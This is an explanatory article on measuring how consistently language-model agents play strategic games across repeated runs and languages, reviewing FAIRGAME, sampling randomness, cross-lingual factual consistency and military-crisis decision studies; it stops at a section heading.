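# Measuring the internal consistency and cross-language stability of language-model agents in strategic games

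## The games, the agents and the two kinds of stability

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on both its own choices and those of the others. Researchers now have language models play games of this kind and record their choices. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a game in which each side collects penalties, and both collect few if they cooperate. The prompt told both copies that they were cooperative. The researchers ran the game ten times in each of five languages (English, Arabic, French, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese), with the same rules and penalties. In English these pairs ended with the lowest penalties, but in the other four languages they ended with the highest.

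A result like this raises two easily confused questions. One is how much ten runs in the same language differ from each other, and the other is how much the typical result changes when the language changes. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the open-source software behind the experiment, proposed a score for each. Internal variability measures differences between runs, and cross-language inconsistency measures differences between languages. To judge how useful these scores are, one needs to know what players have to do in the games and where the variation comes from.

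### Two games

A game has a set of players, a list of actions each player can take, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs can be rewards, which players want to be high, or penalties, which they want to be low.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two people under arrest in separate cells. Each chooses A or B without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are penalties, with player 1's listed first.

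| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 chooses A, player 1 receives a penalty of 6 for choosing A and 10 for choosing B. If player 2 chooses B, player 1's penalty is 0 for A and 2 for B. A is therefore player 1's dominant action, meaning that it gives player 1 a better result whatever player 2 does. Player 2 faces the same penalties, so both choose A and receive 6 each, although each would have received only 2 if both had chosen B. A is therefore defection, the selfish action, and B is cooperation. (A, A) is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can improve its result by changing only its own action. (B, B) is not an equilibrium, because either player could reduce its penalty from 2 to 0 by switching to A.

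The numbers in the table are penalties, so lower is better. If the same four pairs of numbers were rewards, they would also form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but B would be the dominant action and A the cooperative one. Anyone who reads the penalties as rewards will therefore mistake every act of cooperation for a betrayal.

In the second game, the numbers are rewards. The two rewards in each cell add up to zero, so one player wins what the other loses.

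| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | +2, −2 | −2, +2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, +2 | +2, −2 |

Player 1 wants the two choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would gain by switching, so no pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium uses mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each player picks A with probability one half, since an opponent could exploit any other probability, and both average a payoff of 0.

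Security researchers use games like these because the best attack and the best defence depend on each other. For example, an attacker decides whether to break into a network while the defender decides where to spend a limited monitoring budget. A detected attack is a gain for the defender and a loss for the attacker, so a zero-sum game is a natural first model. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits the problem of sharing evidence about intrusions. Organisations are all safer if everyone shares the traces that intruders left in their systems, but each is tempted to read the others' warnings and withhold its own. Proverbio and colleagues chose the two games for uses of this kind.

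The agents played the zero-sum game for one round and the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten, and the number of rounds changes what a sensible player should do. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. A player that cooperates with it for all ten rounds receives a total penalty of 20. A player that always defects receives 0 in the first round and 6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 54. The threat of retaliation can therefore make cooperation the better choice, even though defection (A) is dominant in any single round.

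A player that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth lowers its total from 20 to 18, and the opponent has no eleventh round in which to retaliate. If both players know which round is the last, both have reason to defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they have reason to defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For perfectly rational players who know the length of the game, theory therefore predicts defection throughout. If players do not know the length, they have no last round from which to start this reasoning. Buscemi and colleagues tested both conditions by giving the number of rounds in some prompts and leaving it out of others.

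### How an agent arrives at a choice

An agent in these studies is little more than a language model with a prompt. Before every round, FAIRGAME fills in a template with the agent's neutral name ("agent1" or "agent2"), its persona ("cooperative" or "selfish"), the penalties, the current round number and the history of choices so far. That history is the agent's only information about earlier rounds. The prompt ends with an instruction to output only the choice.

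The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random with those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing it is

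p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, and a low one widens the lead of the favourite. As T approaches zero the likeliest token comes up every time, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw: top-k keeps the k likeliest, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

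Both studies used the settings that the providers recommend, so the four models did not play under equal conditions.

| Model | Temperature | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1.0 | top-p 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.0 for Buscemi and colleagues, 0.9 for Proverbio and colleagues | top-p 1.0 (listed only by Proverbio and colleagues) |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 0.3 | top-p 1.0 |
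| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.9 | top-p 0.6, top-k 40 |

(Both papers list the OpenAI model as GPT-4 among the settings and call it GPT-4o in the results.)

Differences in sampling settings can make models with identical leanings appear to differ in variability. Suppose the choice comes down to a single token, and three models each give A a probability of 70 per cent and B 30 per cent at temperature 1.0. Under GPT-4's settings, the model would answer B in about three repetitions out of ten. Under Mistral's, the low temperature would reduce the probability of B to under 6 per cent, or about once in eighteen. Under Llama's, the model would answer A every time, because A's probability alone exceeds the top-p limit of 0.6 and B is excluded from the draw. Default settings are a reasonable choice for studying how the products behave as most customers use them, but a ranking of these models by variability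 partly reflects their settings.

Researchers cannot always fix this by making the settings equal. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models without a temperature control.

Where the temperature control does exist, setting it to zero removes variation in the answers, but it also hides differences between models. The model that leaned 70 to 30 towards A now answers A every time, and so does a model that leaned 51 to 49. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar warning by Miller that a lower temperature may only move the variance to another part of the estimate, or reduce it by introducing bias.

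Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at that setting as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible. Google Cloud also does not guarantee identical output for a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes randomness that designers deliberately put into a model's output from randomness that comes from the system running the model.

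The second sort begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, Thinking Machines' research blog, Horace He wrote that outputs differ mainly because the server's load varies, and the batch size with it (quoted in Willison, 2025). *GYROval* reports that the company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model and got 80 distinct completions. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

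A difference in the last digit changes the output only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, and the two answers differed from that word on. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often the top-scoring token changes. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through 32,640 token choices, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices, and in each of them the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the unbatched run as a control changed none of the choices.

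In a game the agent answers with a single word, so rounding has few chances to flip the choice, and at a temperature of 0.9 or 1.0 the deliberate random draw is very probably by far the larger source of variation. Rounding matters more in two cases. The first is when the agent has no firm preference between A and B. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that the hardware shifts token probabilities noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. The second is when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, because the chain contains many near-ties between tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a set of competition mathematics problems and measured a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in accuracy when they changed only the type and number of processors and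 the batch size.

A repeated game can amplify a stray choice, whatever its source. An accidental A in round two enters the history that both agents receive in round three. Two repetitions that began with the same prompt then continue from different prompts and can end very differently.

### Stability over repetitions and over languages

Suppose an agent plays the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma five times in English, and its total penalties are 20, 20, 20, 20 and 60. In four repetitions both players cooperated throughout, and in the fifth both defected throughout. The mean is the sum divided by the number of values, 140 / 5 = 28. For the variance, take each value's distance from the mean (−8 four times, and 32), square it, and average the squares: (4 × 64 + 1,024) / 5 = 256. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 16, and it has the advantage of being in penalty points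 again, where the variance is in squared points. Squaring gives extreme values great influence, and the one bad repetition accounts for four fifths of this variance. (Statisticians who estimate a variance from a sample divide by one less than the number of values, which would give 320. With only five or ten repetitions the difference is not trivial.)

Now the same agent plays five times in Arabic and gets 60 every time. The variance among the Arabic repetitions is zero, so the agent is perfectly stable over repetitions in Arabic, but its mean has gone from 28 to 60, so it is not stable over languages. The standard deviation of those two means is also 16. A spread of 16 points can therefore come from repeating one scenario or from translating it, so a study has to measure the two kinds of stability separately. Stability over repetitions is measured across runs with the same game, payoffs,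 language and personas, while stability over languages is measured across the averages of such runs when only the language changes.

An agent can be consistent within each language without being stable across languages, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that chooses A with a probability of 70 per cent in every language will vary from run to run, but its average will be the same in all of them. One that always defects in Arabic and always cooperates in English is consistent within each language but changes its behaviour between them. Real models show both kinds of variation. In the zero-sum game, with both agents told to be cooperative, Proverbio and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved almost at random in English and almost uniformly in French.

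An agent can have both kinds of stability and still play badly. If it always cooperates, in every language, against an opponent that always defects, it receives a penalty of 10 in each round, or 100 over the game. Always defecting would have reduced the total to 60, yet the agent would still score as fully stable on any measure of stability. Stability and correctness are easy to separate in multiple-choice tests, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) checks separately whether a model repeats its answer and whether the answer is correct. A game has no such answer key because the best choice depends on the opponent, and in the zero-sum game an agent that made the same choice every time would be easy to beat.

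## Consistency measures before 2025: facts across languages, decisions in crisis simulations

Researchers first measured stability across languages by asking models factual questions, which have known correct answers. A model that can name the capital of China in English may fail to name it in Greek. Researchers studied the stability of decisions later, mostly within one language.

### The same fact in different languages

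In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) had language models fill gaps in sentences such as "Punta Cana is located in _" in 23 languages. The facts covered 46 kinds of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. The researchers looked most closely at multilingual BERT, an early model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides of them. Of the facts it got right in at least one language, 50 per cent were right in only one and 3 per cent in more than five. For the developer of the messaging service Tencent QQ, it answered "Tencent" in Chinese and "QQ" in English, probably because Chinese text mentions the company more often.

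Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of languages by dividing the number of facts the model got right in both by the number it got right in at least one. The highest result was 34 per cent, for English and Dutch. This ratio depends heavily on accuracy. If a model gets 40 facts right in English and 10 in Greek, the overlap cannot exceed 25 per cent (10/40), even if it gets all ten Greek facts right in English too. The ratio also excludes shared mistakes, although a model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages is consistent.

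Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a measure called RankC to separate consistency from accuracy. Each question comes with a fixed list of candidate answers, about ten on average, which is the same in every language apart from translation. The model gives each candidate a probability, and the researchers sort the candidates from most to least likely. They then compare the two sorted lists from the top. P@j is the share of the first j candidates that the lists have in common, and the score for a question is a weighted average of these shares. With N candidates, the weight of P@j is

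w_j = e^(N − j) / Σ_k e^(N − k),

where k runs from 1 to N. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so agreement at the top of the list counts most. The score for a pair of languages is the average over all questions.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish.

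| j | First j candidates, English prompt | First j candidates, Spanish prompt | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | all three | all three | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. Both lists start with the wrong answer, but this doesn't affect the score. If the Spanish list had been English, Italian, Russian, P@1 would have been 0 and the score 0.33.

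With ten candidates, the first weight is 0.63. A model whose top answer is always the same in two languages therefore scores at least 63 per cent, and Qi and colleagues treat scores around that level or above as high consistency. Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16 per cent on average. Across 17 languages, BLOOM-3b averaged 25 per cent, and XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large about 32 per cent, so all three were closer to chance than to 63 per cent. The BLOOM model with 3 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 560 million (26 per cent against 21) but only slightly more consistent (25 per cent against 23).

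The best predictor of consistency was the number of word pieces two languages share. Qi and colleagues took this to suggest that facts pass between languages mainly through shared spellings, and less through a common store of meaning. They also edited BLOOM-3b so that its English output had Steve Jobs working for Microsoft. After the edit, Apple's share against Microsoft fell from 0.93 to 0.12 in Spanish, which had a high RankC score with English, but only from 0.99 to 0.91 in Greek, which had a low one. RankC is still in use, and *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) define it the same way.

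Agreement on facts is weak evidence of agreement on choices, however. If a model gives two different capitals for China, at least one is wrong, but two different choices in a game can both be reasonable. A choice also depends on how the model interprets the rules, the penalties and its persona, so a model could recall facts perfectly in five languages and cooperate in only one of them.

RankC would also work badly on a game with two actions. With N = 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and P@2 is always 1, so a single decision scores 1 if the model favours the same action in both languages and 0.27 if it doesn't. An agent that chooses A with a probability of 51% in English and 49% in Arabic would score 0.27, although it behaves almost identically in the two languages, while an agent that chooses A with a probability of 51% in English and 99% in Arabic would score 1. RankC is also calculated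 from the model's probabilities rather than from sampled answers, so it doesn't measure how much answers vary between repetitions.

Fierro and Søgaard (2022) studied stability within a language by testing whether models give the same answer to paraphrases of a factual question. According to *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024), the multilingual models Fierro and Søgaard tested were less consistent in 45 other languages than in English.

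### Advice in a simulated military crisis

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, October 2024) examines the consistency of models' decisions. Reports that the US military was testing language models as planning aids prompted the work. Earlier wargame studies had models pick from a list of actions. Shrivastava and colleagues let them write their advice freely, which is closer to how a staff officer would use a model but makes two answers much harder to compare.

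The prompt describes a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to American warships and fire light weapons at a helicopter, and the model has to advise the US president in a short paragraph. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each model, they drew 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.0, compared all 190 pairs and averaged the results. They repeated this procedure 20 times. In a second experiment, an American destroyer then opened fire and caused Chinese casualties, after which China either called for calm or claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan.

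For the comparison, they used BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed to grade machine translations and image captions.

1. A language model turns every token of both texts into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it.
2. For every token in one text and every token in the other, the program computes the cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
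3. Each token keeps only its best match in the other text. The average of the best matches for the first text's tokens is the recall R, and the average for the second text's tokens is the precision P. The two combine into F = 2PR / (P + R).
4. Even unrelated sentences get a fairly high F. The program therefore subtracts a baseline b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divides by 1 − b.

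Shrivastava and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. For example, if the best matches between "withdraw the fleet" and "recall the ships" have similarities of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.85, then P, R and F are all 0.867. With a baseline of 0.6, the rescaled similarity is 0.267 / 0.4 = 0.67, and the inconsistency is 0.33.

To interpret such scores, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter its own answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, and reordering clauses or sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the form of the text gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

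All five models had inconsistency scores well above those produced by synonyms and reordering. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and one typical pair of its answers scored 0.73. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Scores fell when the story continued, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses than a general crisis. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models. Lowering the temperature made answers more consistent, but even at 0.2 the OpenAI models' answers differed by more than synonyms or reordering would explain.

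### Rewording compared with sampling

Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt. They wrote two paraphrases of each bullet point in the crisis description and built 20 prompts by choosing at random, for each point, between the original and its two paraphrases. Another 20 prompts changed the substance by combining five crises, two roles for the model (adviser or automated decision-maker) and two countries to decide for. Each model answered each prompt once. They excluded Claude because its provider does not guarantee identical answers at temperature zero.

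The researchers write in their abstract that, for most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can produce more inconsistency than sampling does. Their detailed results are weaker. Rewording produced clearly less inconsistency than sampling at temperature 1.0, the default, and about as much as sampling at 0.2 (less for GPT-4). Only the prompts with a different crisis, role or country produced as much inconsistency as sampling at 0.6 to 0.8 (1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo), and a different crisis arguably calls for different advice.

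The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may get noticeably different recommendations, even with the temperature set to zero. Translation also changes the wording, so differences between languages may partly come from wording. Researchers tested this possibility directly in 2026.

### What a text-similarity score can miss

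BERTScore compares words in context, but two texts can share nearly all their words and still recommend opposite actions. For example, "Order the task force to return fire if attacked" and "Order the task force not to return fire if attacked" differ by one word. That difference could start a war, but the inconsistency score is likely to be low because every other word has a close match.

The study's own examples show that the score alone does not identify what kind of difference produced it. The texts with a changed meaning averaged 0.37, and they include outright contradictions. In one pair, the original answer is that Americans have been working more hours, and the altered one is that they have been working fewer. Yet two answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39, although both advised calming the situation through diplomatic contact while protecting naval personnel. Two similar pieces of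 advice can therefore score higher than a typical reversal of meaning. The score does sometimes pick up real opposites, as with the 0.83 for a pair in which one answer called for more military exercises and the other for immediate de-escalation.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried a stricter method, in which a second model judged whether two answers logically implied each other. Almost no pairs passed, because each paragraph-long answer contained some detail that the others lacked. Nearly all answers therefore counted as different, and the method could not distinguish the models.

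They also had the models rank 19 fixed actions, from a high-level visit to Taiwan to a full nuclear attack. The inconsistency score was the share of action pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, which is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. GPT-4, the least consistent model in free text, was now among the most consistent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent. A model's relative consistency therefore depended on the form of the answer and on the measure. The ranking score has its own weakness because it treats all pairs of actions alike. If a model swaps its first and second choices, only one of 171 pairs changes order, so the score is 0.006 even though the model's main recommendation has changed.

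### Robustness checks in multi-player games

In a game, the agent's answer is an action, so there is no need to compare texts. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024; later at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025) presented a benchmark of eight games, each played by ten copies of the same model. Scores run from 0 to 100 and mostly reflect how close the agents come to the theoretically best play. Before comparing models, the researchers checked how stable GPT-3.5's scores were.

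They ran each game five times under identical conditions and found little variation in five of the eight games. They then tried six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature made little difference overall, except in a game where players try to guess two thirds of the group's average number. The score in that game rose from 48.0 at temperature 0 to 65.4 at temperature 1.

Wording had a larger effect. GPT-4 wrote four new versions of the instructions, and the researchers checked by hand that the rules had stayed the same. The largest spread was 23.7, in the Diner's Dilemma. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, diners split the bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Two other games had spreads of 14.7 and 11.5. The paper calls these figures variances. If they are on the same scale as the ± values in its results table, rewording moved the Diner's Dilemma score about eight times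 as much as repetition did (23.7 against 2.8). Asking the model to think step by step raised its score in that game by 78.5 points, which means most agents switched from the cheap dish to the expensive one.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-3.5 is robust to changes of temperature and prompt. Their results support this for temperature in most games, but not for prompts. In discussing the rewording test, they concede that a badly phrased prompt can seriously lower the score. They suspect that rewriting introduced misleading information, but a user who writes a new prompt could introduce it too.

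None of these checks varied the language. The scores also average over ten agents and up to twenty rounds, so two runs can end with the same score after different sequences of choices. At the end of 2024, researchers lacked a consistency score for agents that make repeated strategic choices in several languages.

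## FAIRGAME, April 2025: four scores for a model's behaviour in games

FAIRGAME (Framework for AI Agents Bias Recognition using Game Theory) appeared as a preprint in April 2025, and Buscemi and colleagues published it that October in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It combines software that runs the games with four scores that summarise the results. The software makes it easy to repeat a game under controlled changes. The scores are harder to interpret because several of the formulas measure something other than the property described.

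### From a configuration file to a record of play

To run a game, a researcher prepares one configuration file and, for each language, a prompt template. The configuration file specifies the number of rounds, whether the agents know that number, the language model, the prompt languages, the personas and the payoffs. Each template describes the game in ordinary sentences, with blanks for the settings. All the templates draw on the same configuration file, so the payoffs should be identical in every language.

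Proverbio and colleagues print the English template for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives the agent the story, the rules and the goal of minimising its own penalties. That goal suits the selfish persona. An agent with the cooperative persona has to reconcile the goal with its persona, and models may differ in which one they follow.

Buscemi and colleagues wrote the templates in English, machine-translated them, and had a native speaker edit each translation. They also translated the personas but not the agents' names. The editing lowers the risk that a translation changes the rules, but any remaining mistake will look like an effect of language in the results.

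With the files in place, the program works as follows.

1. It checks that the configuration file is complete and that the templates fit it.
2. It lists the games to play. The researcher can ask for every combination of personas or specify particular ones.
3. In each round, it fills in the template in the agent's language.
4. It sends the prompt to the model and converts the reply into one of the two actions.
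5. It works out the payoffs, updates the history and starts the next round. The game ends after the last round, or earlier if the researcher has chosen an outcome that stops it.

FAIRGAME outputs a log for each game, which Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* as a round-by-round record of all agents' actions and payoffs. They later used such logs to estimate which well-known strategy, such as copying the opponent's last move, best fits a model's play. The logs therefore support many analyses besides FAIRGAME's own scores.

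The published pseudocode for a round goes through the agents one at a time and updates the history after each. If someone rebuilt the program exactly as written, the second agent would see the first agent's choice before making its own, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous choices. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, since the program cannot calculate a payoff until it has both choices.

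### The experiment

Buscemi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B in self-play, using the five languages and the unequal sampling settings described earlier. Claude's settings are uncertain because the current version of the paper lists Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, at a temperature of 0.9, as the fourth model but gives results for Claude.

The Prisoner's Dilemma came in three versions. In all of them, a player who defected against a cooperator got a penalty of 0 and the cooperator got 10. The versions differed in the penalties when both players made the same choice.

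| Version | Penalty each if both defect | Penalty each if both cooperate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Harsh | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Mild | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Defection is the dominant action in every version, but over ten rounds a player who thinks ahead has more reason to cooperate in the mild version than in the harsh one. Against the retaliating opponent described earlier, always cooperating instead of always defecting reduces a player's total penalty by 34 points in the conventional version, 22 in the harsh version and 52 in the mild one.

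In the harsh version, two players who take turns exploiting each other get 0 and 10 alternately, for an average of 5, the same as they would get by always cooperating. In the other two versions, steady cooperation is better than taking turns.

The second game was the Battle of the Sexes, named after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The numbers are rewards.

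| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both players want to make the same choice, but player 1 would rather they both chose A and player 2 would rather they both chose B. (A, A) and (B, B) are both Nash equilibria, and nothing in the rules singles out one of them. In a third, mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player chooses its own favourite with probability 10/17. The players then match in only about 48 per cent of rounds and average a reward of 4.1, less than the 7 a player gets when both choose the other player's favourite. Over ten rounds they can do much better by settling on one option or taking turns.

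Every game lasted ten rounds. The agents' personas were both cooperative, both selfish, or one of each, and the agents either knew the number of rounds or did not. Buscemi and colleagues count 18 distinct games per model, which matches three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three persona pairs and two conditions for the number of rounds. With ten repetitions, four models, five languages, ten rounds and two agents, this gives

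18 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 72,000 decisions.

This total seems to omit the Battle of the Sexes. That game had only one set of payoffs, so the same design would add six games per model and 24,000 decisions. The total also doesn't account for whether agents knew their opponent's persona. According to the description of the set-up, they never did, but the charts show results both with and without that knowledge.

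The large number of decisions can make the results look more precise than they are. The 72,000 decisions come from 3,600 games, and decisions within a game depend on earlier rounds. Each scenario, such as Claude playing the mild version in Arabic with two cooperative agents who know the number of rounds, has just ten games.

### How the models played

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually defected. Penalties were generally lower in English, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude, and high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral. Selfish agents exploited cooperative ones, and pairs of selfish agents had high penalties that varied little.

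Buscemi and colleagues report that, except in selfish pairs, agents cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, which is the reverse of the standard prediction. They suggest that the agents could plan with the end of the game in mind. The finding may not be robust, because Proverbio and colleagues report lower penalties in the conventional version when the number of rounds was unknown.

All four models defected more in the harsh version than in the mild one. The gap was larger for Mistral and GPT-4o than for Claude and Llama. Over the ten rounds, Claude and Llama became more cooperative. GPT-4o became more cooperative in the harsh version and less cooperative in the other two.

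In the Battle of the Sexes, all models coordinated better as the game went on. Claude coordinated fairly well at the start and almost perfectly by the end. The other three tended to make opposite choices in the first round, as if each agent were insisting on its own favourite. By the last round, GPT-4o had reached moderate coordination, Mistral was still moderately misaligned, and Llama was largely uncoordinated. The selfish persona sharply reduced payoffs, and all models cooperated more in French than in the other languages.

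This game had a third as many runs as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same imbalance arose in a follow-up on communication between agents, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025). Its Battle of the Sexes results had wide confidence intervals, which the researchers attributed partly to the smaller number of runs.

### A change of story

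A model may cooperate because it tends to, or because it recognises a famous game and recalls what people have written about it. To separate the two explanations, Buscemi and colleagues first asked the models about classic games and found that they knew the rules and best strategies well. They then rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors on an uninhabited island deciding whether to help each other hunt, and replaced the numerical penalties with consequences in words, such as starvation for failing to cooperate.

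The researchers report that cooperation remained high, as in the main experiment. When asked directly, the models identified the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that the test therefore could not separate a cooperative tendency from knowledge of the game.

It is also weak evidence that the story makes no difference. The paper doesn't report cooperation rates for the test or how many times the models played the new version. It describes cooperation as consistently high "in line with" the main results, although those results show mostly defection. The rewrite both changed the story and removed the numbers, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. If failing to cooperate really means starvation, defection may no longer be the dominant action, and the survivors would then be playing a different game. Proverbio and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper for the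 claim that changing the storytelling has "little to no effect" on the outputs, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

A second test gave the agents the identities of historical figures. In games between Adolf Hitler and Mahatma Gandhi, the Hitler agent always defected and the Gandhi agent always cooperated. The penalties gave both agents the same reason to defect, so the difference must have come from what the model associates with the names. This supports the use of neutral names in the main experiment and is another reason to think that wording matters.

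### The four formulas

Buscemi and colleagues summarise the results of these games in four scores per model. In the formulas below, y stands for the results, Mean for an average and Var for a variance. Subscripts show what the average or variance is taken over: a for languages, b for persona pairs, c for whether the agents know the number of rounds, d for rounds, and j for versions of the game. Dividing each score by the maximum, Z, puts it between 0 and 1.

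**Internal variability**, described as the variance of outcomes when a model plays the same scenario several times:

I_V = Var(y) / Z_I

**Cross-language inconsistency**, described as the standard deviation of results for the same game in different languages:

C_I = Mean_{b,c}( Var_a( Mean_d( y_{a,b,c,d} ) ) ) / Z_C

**Sensitivity to payoff**, described as the difference in behaviour between the harsh version (H) and the mild version (M):

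S_P = Mean_d( | y_d^(H) − y_d^(M) | ) / Z_S

**Variability over rounds**, described as the degree to which a model's choices fluctuate across consecutive rounds:

V_R = Mean_j( Var_d( y_{d,j} ) ) / Z_V

The operations apply from the innermost outward, so C_I is computed by averaging over the rounds, taking the variance of those averages across languages, and then averaging the variances over the persona pairs and the two conditions for the number of rounds.

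### The scores by hand

Suppose a model plays a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the conventional penalties, twice in English and twice in Arabic. There is one persona pair, and the agents know the number of rounds. In every round the two agents make the same choice, so each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate or 6 if both defect.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
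| English, first repetition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English, second repetition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Arabic, first repetition | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Arabic, second repetition | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

I_V uses all 16 penalties together. Eight are 2 and eight are 6, so the mean is 4. Each is 2 away from the mean, so the variance is 4.

The calculation of C_I starts with the average over rounds and repetitions within each language, which is 2.5 for English and 5.5 for Arabic. Each average is 1.5 away from their mean of 4, so the variance is 1.5² = 2.25. No further averaging is needed because there is only one persona pair and one condition.

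The value of V_R depends on what one averages first. If one takes the variance over the four rounds separately for each repetition, the two repetitions with constant penalties have a variance of 0 and the other two have a variance of 3, so the average is 1.5. If one first averages the two repetitions in each language, the English sequence becomes 2, 2, 2, 4 and the Arabic one 4, 6, 6, 6, each with a variance of 0.75. If one also averages over languages, the single remaining sequence is 3, 4, 4, 5, with a variance of 0.5.

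These are the values before division by Z. The last version of V_R is probably the closest to the printed formula, which indexes results only by the round and the version of the game. It also hides the most, because changes in opposite directions cancel out before they are measured.

### Descriptions and formulas that do not match

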